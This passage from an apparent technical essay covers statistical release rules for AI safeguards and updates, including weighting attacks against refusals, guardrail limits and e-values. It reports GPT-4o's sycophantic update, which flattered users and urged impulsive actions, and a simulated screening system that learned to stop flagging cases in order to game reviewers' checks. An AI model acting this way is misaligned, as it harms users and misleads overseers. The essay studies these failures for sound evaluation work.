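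The answers are hypothetical and may not transfer from one population to another. Eglovitch (2026), in *European groups weigh in on ICH E22 guideline on patient preference studies*, reports that European organisations have questioned how to adapt results from one region for use in another. An AI developer with users in many countries would have the same difficulty. The FDA considers patients' preferences alongside the evidence on safety and effectiveness, but it won't approve a drug without substantial evidence of effectiveness, even if patients want it.

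The easiest way to get weights is to infer them from past decisions. Suppose the developer once adopted a safeguard that prevented five successful attacks per million requests but added 20,000 refusals, and rejected another that would have prevented two but added 30,000. If those decisions reflected only attacks and refusals, V lies between 4,000 and 15,000. This range includes the break-even value of 5,000, so it doesn't settle the present case. The developer may also have been wrong before, or had other reasons. EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2012) gives past decisions a smaller role. In the last of its 12 steps, the decision-maker considers whether a decision is consistent with similar earlier ones and what precedent it might set. The draft rules on preference studies don't cover preferences inferred from actual behaviour.

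Drug regulators disagree about how far to rely on such numbers. Chisholm, Sharry and Phillips (2022), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities*, write that the EMA and the FDA have embraced models of this kind for approval decisions. The FDA's 2023 guidance is much more cautious. It says benefit-risk assessment "inevitably involves a qualitative, subjective judgment", which numerical analysis may inform but does not determine. The FDA kept the word "inevitably" even though members of ISPE, a society of researchers who study drug safety and use, had asked for "often" instead, pointing out that the agency had recently used quantitative methods itself.

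There is little evidence that such models improve decisions. In the EMA tests, 19 participants rated the modelling an average of 1.12 points higher than their usual process on a seven-point scale, so the assessors liked the workshops, but nobody tested whether the workshops improved their decisions. The FDA is also right that judgement is unavoidable, since someone has to choose V. But leaving the exchange rate unstated doesn't make it less subjective, and makes it harder for others to challenge.

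*Analysis*, by the European drug safety research consortium PROTECT, gives three reasonable conditions for when informal weighing is enough: there are few criteria, there are few options, and it is intuitively clear which criteria matter more and by how much. The safeguard comparison has only two options and two metrics, but few people have a clear intuition about whether one successful attack is worse than 5,000 refusals.

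### Reporting the range of weights

The developer only needs to know whether V is above or below the break-even value, so it should report that value along with the decision. The table shows how the case for the candidate changes with V, in refusals per million requests.

| Value of one successful attack (V) | Net gain | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −4,000 | 3,105 | −1.29 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
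| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8,544 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 15,000 | 16,279 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 80,056 | 1.19 |

As V increases, refusals matter less and z approaches 1.25, its value when attacks were the only metric. Because z never reaches 1.645, a developer that requires significance at 0.05 would keep the incumbent no matter how bad it considered an attack.

The break-even value of 5,000 is uncertain. If the true improvement were one standard error smaller than the estimate and the true rise in refusals one standard error larger, the break-even value would be 40,000. If both errors were in the opposite direction, it would be about 1,100. If the candidate doesn't reduce attack success at all, no value of V justifies the extra refusals. The developer should therefore report the table as well as the break-even value.

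The EMA's 2011 report gives a range of this kind for Drug X. The lower dose is the best option when the harmful effects together carry between about 7% and 74% of the total weight, and the assessors gave them 42.7%. To prefer the placebo, they would have to increase the weight of harms relative to benefits almost fourfold. People who disagree about the exact weights can therefore still agree on the lower dose.

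The modellers also tested the effect of moving the joint-damage figures by one standard deviation, against the drug and in favour of the placebo, and the placebo came out ahead. But a standard deviation measures how much individual patients differ, which is much larger than the uncertainty in a large group's average. In the safeguard example, the same mistake would be to vary the improvement by 32 points (the spread of individual scores) instead of 0.8 points (the standard error).

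With many metrics, the modeller can vary each weight in turn to see whether the decision changes. The software in the EMA tests shows a red bar if changing a weight by less than five points out of 100 would change the decision, a yellow bar for five to 15 points and a green bar for more. It shows no bar if no weight on that metric would change the decision. Varying the weights one at a time shows decision-makers which disagreements are worth discussing, but it can miss cases where small changes to several weights together would reverse the decision.

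PROTECT also recommends stochastic multi-criteria acceptability analysis, in which a computer draws many sets of weights at random and counts how often each option wins. Suppose the developer thinks V lies between 1,000 and 100,000 and spreads the probability evenly on a log scale, so that a value between 1,000 and 2,000 is as likely as one between 10,000 and 20,000. The candidate then wins in 65% of draws. This share depends on the range chosen and ignores the size of the gain or loss in each draw. A developer that is merely unsure of V should use its average, here about 21,500, because the net gain is linear in V. Averaging is harder to defend when different people assign different values to V.

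No weights are needed when one option dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. If the candidate had lowered both attack success and over-refusal, it would be the better choice on these estimates for every positive V. Developers can sometimes create a dominant option by changing the design. Cunningham and colleagues built a classifier that read each answer together with its prompt. They found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, less than half the rate on the older design, but the new classifier cost about 50% more to run. Whether it was worth the extra cost depended on how much Anthropic valued having fewer vulnerabilities. They then added a cheap first stage that passed only about a tenth of the traffic to the expensive classifier. Together with other improvements, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4 at almost the same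 rate of vulnerabilities. The revised system was better than the older design on both measures, so Anthropic could choose between them without deciding how much a vulnerability mattered.

Dominance covers only the metrics that the developer has measured. A candidate can beat the incumbent on all of them and still be worse.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company decided to release the update.

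Most of the evidence before the release was positive. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets, generally looked good, including those of behaviour. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The negative evidence came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about the change in tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy.

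OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published principles for model behaviour discouraged it, but no test in the release process measured it. This is equivalent to giving sycophancy a weight of zero in a loss function, so adjusting the weights on the other metrics would not have revealed the problem. The testers' unease was the only sign of it, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on subjective comments alone. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

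The user feedback was weaker evidence for the update than it seemed, because it was not independent of the training. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI also used such ratings as one of its measures in A/B tests. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not it has become more useful. OpenAI acknowledged that this kind of feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show the problem in enough detail.

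OpenAI had made several changes, including the new reward signal and better use of memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding up the measured gains from each change would have overestimated the value of the combined update.

OpenAI could have delayed the release to run a test designed around the testers' concerns, although it describes the choice as one between releasing the update and withholding it. Its account gives no figures for the A/B results, so outsiders can't calculate the downside of a delay. But the update was one in a series of changes to personality and helpfulness, and the downside of waiting a week would probably have been small compared with that of exposing hundreds of millions of people to a model that might encourage harmful decisions.

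The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The quick withdrawal limited the harm but could not undo decisions users had already made on the model's advice.

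OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback directly before a release. Its largest change was to treat problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. Previously, the tests that could block a release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI committed to blocking releases because of indirect measurements or qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good, so under this policy a high approval rating can no longer compensate for a serious problem with the model's behaviour.

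## Setting limits on metrics that must not get worse

A developer that can't decide how many extra refusals it would accept to stop one attack can choose one metric to improve and set a tolerance for how much each of the others may worsen. It then adopts the candidate only if the main metric improves and every other metric passes a non-inferiority test. Technology companies call these other metrics guardrails, and drug trials similarly distinguish measures of efficacy from measures of safety.

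### Significantly worse but within the limit

In the safeguard example, the candidate raises over-refusal by 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.3 points. The rise is significantly above zero (p = 0.048). But its upper one-sided 95% bound is 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.3 = 0.99 points, so the candidate still passes a non-inferiority test with a tolerance of one point.

Both statements are true because one test rejects the null hypothesis that over-refusal did not rise, and the other rejects the null hypothesis that it rose by one point or more. The estimated rise is halfway between zero and one point, so both tests reject narrowly, with the same p-value of 0.048.

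A result can be both significantly worse than zero and significantly better than the tolerance only if the tolerance is larger than 2 × 1.645 = 3.29 standard errors, which is 0.987 points here. With half as many harmless prompts, the standard error would be 0.42 points and no result could pass both tests.

Setting the tolerance requires a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. A one-point rise in the refusal rate means about 10,000 extra refusals per million requests. If those requests include 100 attacks, a one-point drop in the attack success rate stops one of them. A developer that would accept this trade is treating one successful attack as at least as bad as about 10,000 refusals.

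The best significance level for testing the limit also depends on how bad it is to wrongly release the candidate compared with wrongly blocking it. Suppose the candidate either raises over-refusal by one point, which is unacceptable, or doesn't change it, and the developer considers the two equally likely. If both errors are equally bad, the formula for a single metric gives a best level of 0.048, close to the conventional 0.05. If wrongly blocking the candidate is four times as bad as wrongly releasing it, the best level is 0.105, and the developer can accept an observed rise of up to 0.62 points.

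### When to divide alpha

When a developer tests several metrics, whether it should correct alpha for the number of tests depends on how it combines the results.

If the developer releases a candidate only when it passes the test for every limit, each test can use the full alpha. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. A candidate that breaks a limit passes the test for that limit with probability at most alpha, so the probability that it passes every test and is released is also at most alpha. This holds for any number of limits, and the metrics don't need to be independent.

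If a candidate needs to succeed on only one metric, each added metric gives a useless candidate another chance to pass by luck. With ten independent metrics tested at 0.05, the chance of at least one false success is about 40%, and the developer needs a Bonferroni correction to bring it back to at most 5%.

The same proof allows each limit to have its own alpha. A developer could test a limit on dangerous chemistry answers at 0.01 and a limit on over-refusal at 0.10. A candidate that breaks the chemistry limit would then have at most a 1% chance of passing, whatever happens on the other metric.

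Every added limit makes a good candidate less likely to pass, because the candidate must meet all of them. If ten independent tests each have 80% power, a good candidate's chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

### Thirty-two groups of test items

Zhang and colleagues extended their simulation of a slightly too harmful update to as many as 32 groups of test items, such as languages or subjects, with 512 items in each. The harmful candidate still lowers the score by 0.022 in one group, more than the tolerance of 0.020, but raises it by 0.08 in all the others. With 32 groups, its average score rises by almost 0.08, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the harm. The safe candidate raises the score by 0.01 in every group. The table shows how often each rule allowed each candidate to be released in 20,000 trials.

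| Candidate and rule | 1 group | 8 groups | 32 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful candidate, no detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Harmful candidate, exact non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Safe candidate, exact non-inferiority | 96% | 69% | 24% |
| Safe candidate, exact non-inferiority with alpha divided by the number of groups | 96% | 16% | 0% |

Under the no-detected-harm rule, the tester divides alpha by the number of groups to avoid false alarms. With 32 groups, the tester declares harm only if a group's p-value is at or below 0.0016. A stricter threshold makes harm harder to detect, so each added group makes the harmful candidate easier to release.

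Dividing alpha among the non-inferiority tests is a safer mistake, but it reduces power. With 32 groups, it lowers the harmful release rate from 2.6% to 0.05%, but the safe candidate never passes. Collecting more data is a better remedy for low power. With 2,048 items per group and undivided alpha, the safe candidate passes almost every time and the harmful one passes 1.6% of the time.

Power also depends on whether the groups' results move together. When the random variation was identical in all 32 groups, the safe candidate passed 96% of the time with 512 items per group, because a lucky or unlucky draw affected every group at once. A developer with many overlapping metrics therefore loses less power than one with the same number of independent metrics.

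The 5% guarantee does not cap the share of released candidates that are harmful. With 32 groups of 512 items each, if half of all candidates were like the harmful one and half like the safe one, about one release in ten would be harmful because the safe candidates fail so often.

### Spotify's rule

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify, the audio streaming company, combines these ideas. Spotify's experimentation platform recommends releasing a change only if all of the following are true:

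- At least one success metric improves significantly.
- Every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior.
- No metric is significantly worse.
- No quality check fails, such as the check that users were split between the two versions as planned.

In one of their examples, a team wants people to play more minutes of music. The team uses podcast minutes as a guardrail to check that it isn't just moving listeners from podcasts to music. The platform also watches for a significant rise in the share of users whose app crashes.

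Because a change needs to improve only one success metric, Spotify divides alpha by the number of success metrics. It tests each guardrail at the full alpha and corrects the Type II error rate instead. If a decision rule uses only success metrics and G guardrails, each test must have a Type II error rate of at most β/(G + 1) to keep the rate for the whole decision within β. The added 1 covers the requirement that some success metric improves. A good change can fail at any of these G + 1 points, and the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which is at most β.

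This correction requires more data. For 80% power overall, a comparison with one success metric and one guardrail needs 90% power on each, which takes about 39% more data than 80% power on each. With ten guardrails, each metric needs about 98% power, which takes about 2.3 times as much data as 80% power.

Schultzberg and colleagues tested the correction in simulations with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent. A change that was good on every metric passed the full rule only 26% of the time without any correction and 32% of the time with a correction to alpha alone. Correcting the Type II error rate as well raised this to 86%, above the 80% target. A change with no effect on any metric passed the corrected rule about 4% of the time.

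The requirement that no metric be significantly worse blocks a change only when the test detects harm. Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that meeting it is not evidence of safety. They include it because it needs no tolerance, so teams without statistical training can use it to catch large regressions. They also apply it to guardrails, in case the tolerance is too wide. A test with a very large sample could then block a change for a real but trivial worsening, even one well within the tolerance.

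In the safeguard example, the candidate would pass the over-refusal limit of one point. It would also pass the check for significant worsening, because Spotify divides alpha by the number of such checks, and the p-value of 0.048 is above 0.05/2. It would fail only because its improvement on attacks is not significant at 0.05. If the developer instead used the level of 0.243 it calculated for a loss ratio of 1/4, the candidate would pass the whole rule.

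### A published two-point margin

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used a tolerance in both directions to study scaffolds, the software around a model that organises its work. He gave six models the same safety questions directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 responses. The scaffolds were ReAct, which lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools; multi-agent, which adds a critic; and map-reduce, which splits each question into smaller tasks.

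Before collecting the data, Gringras registered an equivalence margin of two percentage points, which he considered the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. An equivalence test combines two non-inferiority tests, one in each direction. At the 5% level, a scaffold passes if the 90% confidence interval for its effect lies entirely between −2 and +2 points.

Averaged over all the questions, the ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds each lowered the safety score by 0.8 points compared with direct questioning, with intervals of −1.2 to −0.3 and −1.4 to −0.3 points respectively. Both drops were statistically significant (corrected p = 0.017), but they were small enough for both scaffolds to count as equivalent to direct questioning. The map-reduce scaffold lowered the score by 7.3 points.

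Gringras also specified margins of one, three and five points as sensitivity checks. Based on his intervals, ReAct and multi-agent would pass at three and five points but fail at one, so his conclusion about them depends on whether a one-point fall matters. Map-reduce would fail at all three margins. ReAct and multi-agent still passed at two points when he used standard errors that ignore the pairing of questions, which made the intervals wider.

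The averages hide large differences between the four benchmarks. The table gives the change in the safety score in percentage points, with 90% intervals.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias (BBQ) | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.3) | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5) | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5) |
| Sycophancy | 0.3 (−1.1 to 1.7) | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 0.2 (−1.5 to 2.1) |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3) | 4.1 (3.2 to 5.1) | −19.4 (−20.5 to −18.1) |
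| Refusals (XSTest and OR-Bench) | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) | −0.5 (−1.2 to 0.3) | 6.7 (5.0 to 8.4) |

Only four of the 12 comparisons pass the equivalence test. Another four fail only because the scaffold might improve the score by more than two points, so eight would pass if a developer cared only about worsening and applied the lower limit alone. But every scaffold fails the lower limit on at least one benchmark. A developer that required a scaffold to pass on all four benchmarks would therefore reject all three, including the two that look equivalent on average.

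A fixed margin also means different things at different starting points, as Gringras points out. A two-point fall in the share of questions answered safely doubles a model's unsafe answers if it starts at 98%, but raises them by about 7% if it starts at 70%.

### Choosing the limit after the results

A developer that sees the upper bound of 0.99 points before setting its tolerance can choose a tolerance of one point. If it would have accepted two points after a worse result, its real tolerance was two points, and the 5% guarantee applies only to candidates that worsen the metric by more than that.

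Loosening the tolerance is most tempting when the test is too small. In Zhang and colleagues' digits study, in which no candidate passed, each digit had only about 36 test examples and the tolerance was 0.03. Their cautious bound subtracted about 0.41 from the estimated change in accuracy, so a candidate would have needed an observed improvement of about 0.38 on every digit, which is impossible when the incumbent is already more than 90% accurate. They kept the tolerance at 0.03 and calculated that reducing the subtracted amount to 0.03 would take about 6,700 examples per digit. They recommend basing tolerances on how a change would affect users, never on how uncertain the results turned out to be.

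The developer can also cheat by choosing which inputs the limit covers. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, certify that an update rarely changes a model's decisions outside the area it was meant to affect, such as medical questions. A developer who defined that area after training could include every decision that changed and report no unintended changes. Usama and Qadir therefore have the developer define the area before training and publish a hash of the definition, a digital fingerprint that would expose any later edit.

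### Small losses that add up

A tolerance that is reasonable for one update can be harmful over many. Suppose each new safeguard raises over-refusal by half a percentage point, and the developer compares it only with the previous safeguard, allowing an increase of one point each time. After ten updates, the rate has risen by five points, or about 50,000 additional refusals per million harmless requests. Larger tests don't prevent this, because each update is within the tolerance. With 8,000 harmless prompts instead of 2,000, each update would pass about 95% of the time instead of about half the time.

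Statisticians who work on drug trials call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies it in diagnostic software. The paper calls an update acceptable if it is non-inferior on both sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and better on at least one.

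In one simulation, the tolerance was five points, and each update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. Each update was within the tolerance compared with the previous model, but every two updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. When the approval policy compared each update only with the latest approved model, sensitivity and specificity both fell well below those of the original model.

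Comparing every update with the original model would stop this decline, but later updates could still undo any improvements made since. Feng and colleagues instead require each update to be acceptable compared with every model approved so far. In their simulations, this controlled bio-creep but made the process somewhat slower. When the proposed models improved for a while and then alternated between decline and improvement, checking only against the latest model gave the best average performance, because that policy used a more lenient significance level.

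Zhang and colleagues suggest using either a fixed reference model or a total tolerance shared across releases. Usama and Qadir show how quickly such a total can run out. If each update may change up to 5% of decisions outside its intended area, the guaranteed limit on the total change reaches 100% after 20 updates. The true change could be much smaller, since later updates may alter the same decisions again or reverse earlier changes.

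*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes an automated release process for a model that trains on problems it sets itself. A new version must improve significantly, and its accuracy on the test set of every earlier release may not drop by more than five points. A check that nobody ran counts as a failure, so a version cannot pass by skipping one. The limit prevents gradual decline only if the developer measures each drop from a fixed score. If the developer measures from the latest release, five successive drops of five points could add up to 25 points.

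Averages can also hide individual results that got worse. In Usama and Qadir's experiments with medical and legal updates to two models, overall accuracy outside the intended area moved by at most 1.3 points, while 7% to 13% of decisions there switched between right and wrong. Similarly, the candidate safeguard's 0.5-point rise in over-refusal consists of 23 newly refused prompts and 13 newly answered ones. A safeguard can therefore meet a limit on the average rate while refusing people who would previously have received an answer.

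### Limits that nothing can pass

If a limit is too tight, the developer will reject good candidates. With a tolerance of half a percentage point and 2,000 harmless prompts, a candidate could pass only if the test showed almost no rise in over-refusal. A candidate whose true over-refusal rate had not changed would fail about half the time.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) measured the harm from an overly strict limit in a simulated screening system for a lender. The system flags suspicious cases and searches for a correction to its own procedure after the regulator changes the rules. A correction must significantly reduce errors and may make no more than 0.5% of previously correct answers wrong. In the hardest version of the task, the test rejected exactly the right correction 24 times, and only five of ten runs recovered. The simulation randomly flipped 2% of outcomes, and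 the right correction changed so many answers that this noise alone pushed it over the limit. With a limit of 1%, all ten runs recovered.

The system adopted no harmful correction under either limit, so the experiment shows the downside of the tighter limit but not its possible benefit. Reviewers saw every false alarm but checked only 5% of the cases that the system cleared. Without a limit, the system adopted any correction that reduced the errors reviewers saw. It learned to stop flagging cases, and in 49 of 90 runs it ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged.

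### Choosing between limits and weights

Under a set of limits, a large gain on one metric can't make up for a loss on another that exceeds its limit. Suppose the developer considers one successful attack as bad as 10,000 refusals, and a million requests contain 100 attacks. A candidate that lowers attack success by three points and raises over-refusal by 1.2 points prevents three successful attacks, equivalent to 30,000 refusals, and adds 12,000 refusals. It is clearly worth adopting, but it breaks a one-point limit on over-refusal. Another candidate lowers attack success by 0.2 points and raises over-refusal by 0.6 points. It prevents harm equivalent to 2,000 refusals and adds 6,000 refusals, yet with enough data it would show a significant improvement in attack success and stay within the limit.

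Weights avoid both mistakes if the developer knows roughly what they should be. They also combine all the metrics into one test of net gain, so a good candidate doesn't have to pass a long series of tests. But Schultzberg and colleagues found weighting hard to apply in a large company. Agreeing on one combined metric takes long research, a single metric may not suit every part of the business, and teams struggle to interpret a complicated formula. A team can understand a limit on crashes without knowing how many crashes an extra minute of music is worth.

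Limits are also the better choice when the loss jumps at some point, for example because a law or contract sets a maximum. They suit harms that the developer won't accept in exchange for gains elsewhere, such as the failure of a safeguard in one language when it works well on average. A separate limit for each language would protect speakers of that language even if they made up only 1% of the traffic and so had little effect on a weighted average.

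The developer can combine the two methods by setting limits on the few losses it would refuse however large the gain elsewhere, and using weights for everything else. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that a developer that cares about the average should add it as another requirement, because a candidate can stay within every tolerance and still be worse on average. In the safeguard example, the developer could require that over-refusal rise by less than one point and that the net gain be positive. With one attack counted as 10,000 refusals, the candidate meets both conditions if a positive estimate of the net gain is enough. It fails if the net gain must be significant at 0.05, because its p-value is 0.28.

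## Fixing the threshold in advance, and losses that change afterwards

A developer that chooses the inputs to a threshold formula after seeing the results can mislead itself, even if the formula is right. The candidate safeguard's p-value of 0.106 is below the significance level calculated for a loss ratio of 1/4 but above the level for a ratio of 4. A team that likes the candidate could look at the p-value first and then decide that missed improvements are very serious. If it would have accepted any ratio down to 1/4 to adopt the safeguard, its real significance level is 0.243, whatever ratio it reports.

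Sometimes the losses change after the test, for example because a company publicly releases a model it had built for its own staff. Ordinary significance tests may then lose their guarantee. Statisticians have developed another measure of evidence, the e-value, that still provides a guarantee in such cases.

### What to write down before the test

The developer should record every choice that could change the decision. For the safeguard example, the plan might look like this:

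| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actions | Adopt the candidate for all traffic, or keep the incumbent |
| Metrics | Attack success rate and over-refusal rate |
| Losses and tolerances | Loss ratio of 1/4; over-refusal must rise by less than one point |
| Threshold | One-sided level of 0.243 for attacks and 0.05 for the over-refusal limit |
| Sample size | 1,600 adversarial and 2,000 harmless prompts |
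| Stopping rule | One analysis, after grading every answer |
| Fallback | Keep the incumbent; any new attempt uses new prompts |

The level of 0.243 also depends on even prior odds and a two-point improvement worth detecting, so the plan should state both. The plan can also set conditional levels, such as 0.243 for the developer's own app and 0.036 for a version sold to schools, where the developer considers refusals much worse. This is safe as long as the test results don't influence which version the developer builds.

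Zhang and colleagues add an error budget for developers that test one candidate after another. If the significance levels for all attempts add up to 0.05, the chance of ever releasing an unacceptable candidate is at most 5%. A developer could use 0.025 for the first attempt and halve the level each time, but the tenth attempt would have a level of about 0.00005, which almost no candidate could meet. Starting a new budget each year is more practical, but it limits the chance of an error only within that year.

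### Claiming the strictest level that a result passes

Analysts often report a result as significant at 0.05, 0.01 or 0.001, whichever is the strictest level its p-value passes. This overstates the evidence, and *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (Koning, 2025) measures by how much.

If the null hypothesis is true, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An analyst who fixes the level at 0.05 rejects 5% of the time, so the ratio of the rejection rate to the claimed level is 1. To extend this ratio to levels chosen after the data, Koning counts each rejection at level a as 1/a and each non-rejection as zero. The average should still be at most 1. For the analyst with three levels, it is 2.7:

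| p-value | Probability if the null is true | Claimed level | Value of 1/a | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Above 0.05 | 0.950 | None | 0 | 0 |

With only the levels 0.05 and 0.01, the average is 1.8. Adding stricter levels raises it, and it is infinite if the analyst claims the p-value itself as the level.

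This analyst still rejects a true null hypothesis only 5% of the time. The harm comes from people who take larger risks because the claim sounds stronger. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a funder who wants to invest more in a drug because its trial, run at a significance level of 0.05, produced a p-value below 0.001.

Loosening the level after a disappointing result also breaks the guarantee. If an analyst tests at 0.05 and falls back on 0.15 when the result is not significant at that level, the average ratio is 0.05/0.05 + 0.10/0.15 = 1.67. *The stable false discovery rate* (2026) proves that ordinary p-values keep the average at or below 1 if stronger evidence can only loosen the level. But analysts usually want to claim a stricter level when the evidence is stronger.

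### Choosing among many candidates

Choosing a candidate after seeing the test results causes a similar problem. In the simulated search by Zhang and colleagues, each of the 100 candidates lowered the score by 0.0205, slightly more than the tolerance of 0.02, and went through a non-inferiority test on 2,048 items. A single candidate passed less than 4% of the time, but because the rule was to release any candidate that passed, the search ended in a harmful release 97.5% of the time.

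The simulated results were independent. Real candidates often come from the same training run and face the same prompts, so their results tend to be correlated. This would lower the error rate, though it could still be far above 5%.

Zhang and colleagues describe three corrections:

- Divide alpha by the number of candidates. This cut harmful releases to 3.0%.
- Use separate development data to put the candidates in order, then test them in that order at the full alpha and stop at the first failure. A harmful release requires the first unacceptable candidate in the order to pass, which has a probability of at most 5%.
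- Use development data to choose one candidate, then test only that one at the full alpha.

The first correction greatly reduces power. With 100 candidate safeguards, each would need a p-value of 0.0005 or less, which requires an observed improvement of 2.6 points on 1,600 prompts. A candidate with a true two-point improvement would pass only 21% of the time, compared with 80% for a single test at 0.05. The other two corrections work well only if the development data are good enough to rank a strong candidate first.

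### Losses that become known after the data

A developer can follow its plan exactly and then find that the decision has changed. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2024) describes a vaccine trial whose organisers plan to vaccinate everyone over 60 if they reject the null hypothesis of low efficacy. The p-value is tiny, and the virus may be spreading much faster than expected, so they consider vaccinating everyone over 40 instead. Vaccinating this larger group would increase the loss if the vaccine did not work well.

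The same could happen with a safeguard. Suppose the developer planned to use the candidate in its own app, where a useless candidate would cause a loss of 20 units through extra refusals. After a strong result, managers propose using it for business customers as well, with a possible loss of 100, or licensing it to other companies, with a possible loss of 500. The developer wants an expected loss of at most 1 unit if the candidate is useless.

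It might choose the widest use for which the p-value times the loss is at most 1. This means using the candidate in the app if p is at most 0.05, for business customers if p is at most 0.01, and for licensing if p is at most 0.002. Grünwald does this calculation with the same losses. If the candidate is useless, the expected loss is

0.04 × 20 + 0.008 × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6,

which is 2.6 times the limit. Any one of these uses would meet the limit if it were the only alternative to keeping the incumbent. The developer exceeds the limit because it switches to a use with a larger loss just when the p-value is small. With more options, the expected loss can grow without bound.

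The developer could correct for this if it knew how managers would have responded to every possible result. Grünwald points out that usually nobody knows this. The people involved know only the decision they finally face.

Ordinary p-values remain reliable when the losses change, as long as a wrong adoption can cause only one size of loss and that size does not depend on the data. If the developer had signed the contract with business customers before the test, or would have signed it after any result, it could recalculate the threshold. The developer therefore has to ask whether the model's use would have widened without the good result.

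### E-values and post-hoc p-values

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Ramdas and Wang (2025) note in their textbook, *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, that statisticians used such quantities for decades before naming them around 2020. One example is the likelihood ratio f₁/f₀, where f₁ and f₀ are the probabilities of a result under a fully specified alternative hypothesis and a fully specified null hypothesis. Its average under the null hypothesis is the sum of f₀ × (f₁/f₀) over all possible results. The f₀ terms cancel, leaving the sum of f₁, which is 1.

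Grünwald replaces the p-value rule with one under which the developer chooses the widest use whose loss, if the candidate is useless, is no more than the e-value times the limit on expected loss. The e-value for a useless candidate averages at most 1, so the expected loss is at most the limit, however managers arrived at the options. He also proved that every rule with this guarantee relies on an e-value, except for rules that the developer could improve on without any disadvantage.

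The developer still has to fix in advance both the formula for the e-value, including the two-point alternative, and the limit on expected loss. Grünwald suggests setting this limit equal to the loss from doing nothing when action was needed.

Koning expresses the same idea in terms of p-values. He calls p a post-hoc p-value if, under the null hypothesis, the ratio of rejection (1 if the analyst rejects, 0 if not) to the claimed level averages at most 1, however the analyst chooses the level. The ratio is largest when the analyst claims the smallest level that leads to rejection, which is p itself, and it then equals 1/p. The guarantee therefore holds for every analyst exactly when 1/p averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis, which means that 1/p is an e-value.

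Suppose the candidate had lowered the attack success rate by two points in the test instead of one. With a standard error of 0.8 points, z is 2.5 and the ordinary p-value is 0.006. The likelihood ratio for a true two-point improvement is

exp(2.5 × 2.5 − 2.5²/2) = exp(3.125) = 22.8,

so the post-hoc p-value is 1/22.8 = 0.044. The developer can claim significance at 0.05 even if it chose that level after seeing the data, but it can't claim 0.01. It can use the candidate in its app, where the possible loss of 20 is below 22.8. Under the p-value rule, it would also have used the candidate for business customers. The one-point improvement in the original example has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a post-hoc p-value of 1, so it supports no claim at all.

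The method also works for several metrics. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) extends the guarantee to sets of hypotheses when the significance level is chosen after seeing the data. It also explains why the corresponding p-value methods would not be expected to have this guarantee.

### The cost in power

This freedom makes real improvements harder to detect. To reject at 0.05 with an ordinary test, the developer needs a likelihood ratio of 2.7, which corresponds to an observed improvement of 1.32 points. With the e-value, it needs a ratio of 20, or an improvement of 1.96 points. Koning gives a similar comparison for a smaller effect, where the cut-off rises from about 3.14 to 20.

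If the developer can list the possible losses in advance, it doesn't need complete freedom to change the loss afterwards. With the three losses of 20, 100 and 500, it can divide each p-value cut-off by 2.6, which reduces the expected loss to exactly 1 unit. The cut-off for the app falls from 0.05 to 0.019. The table compares the three approaches for a candidate with a true two-point improvement.

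| Rule for using the candidate in the app | Observed improvement needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
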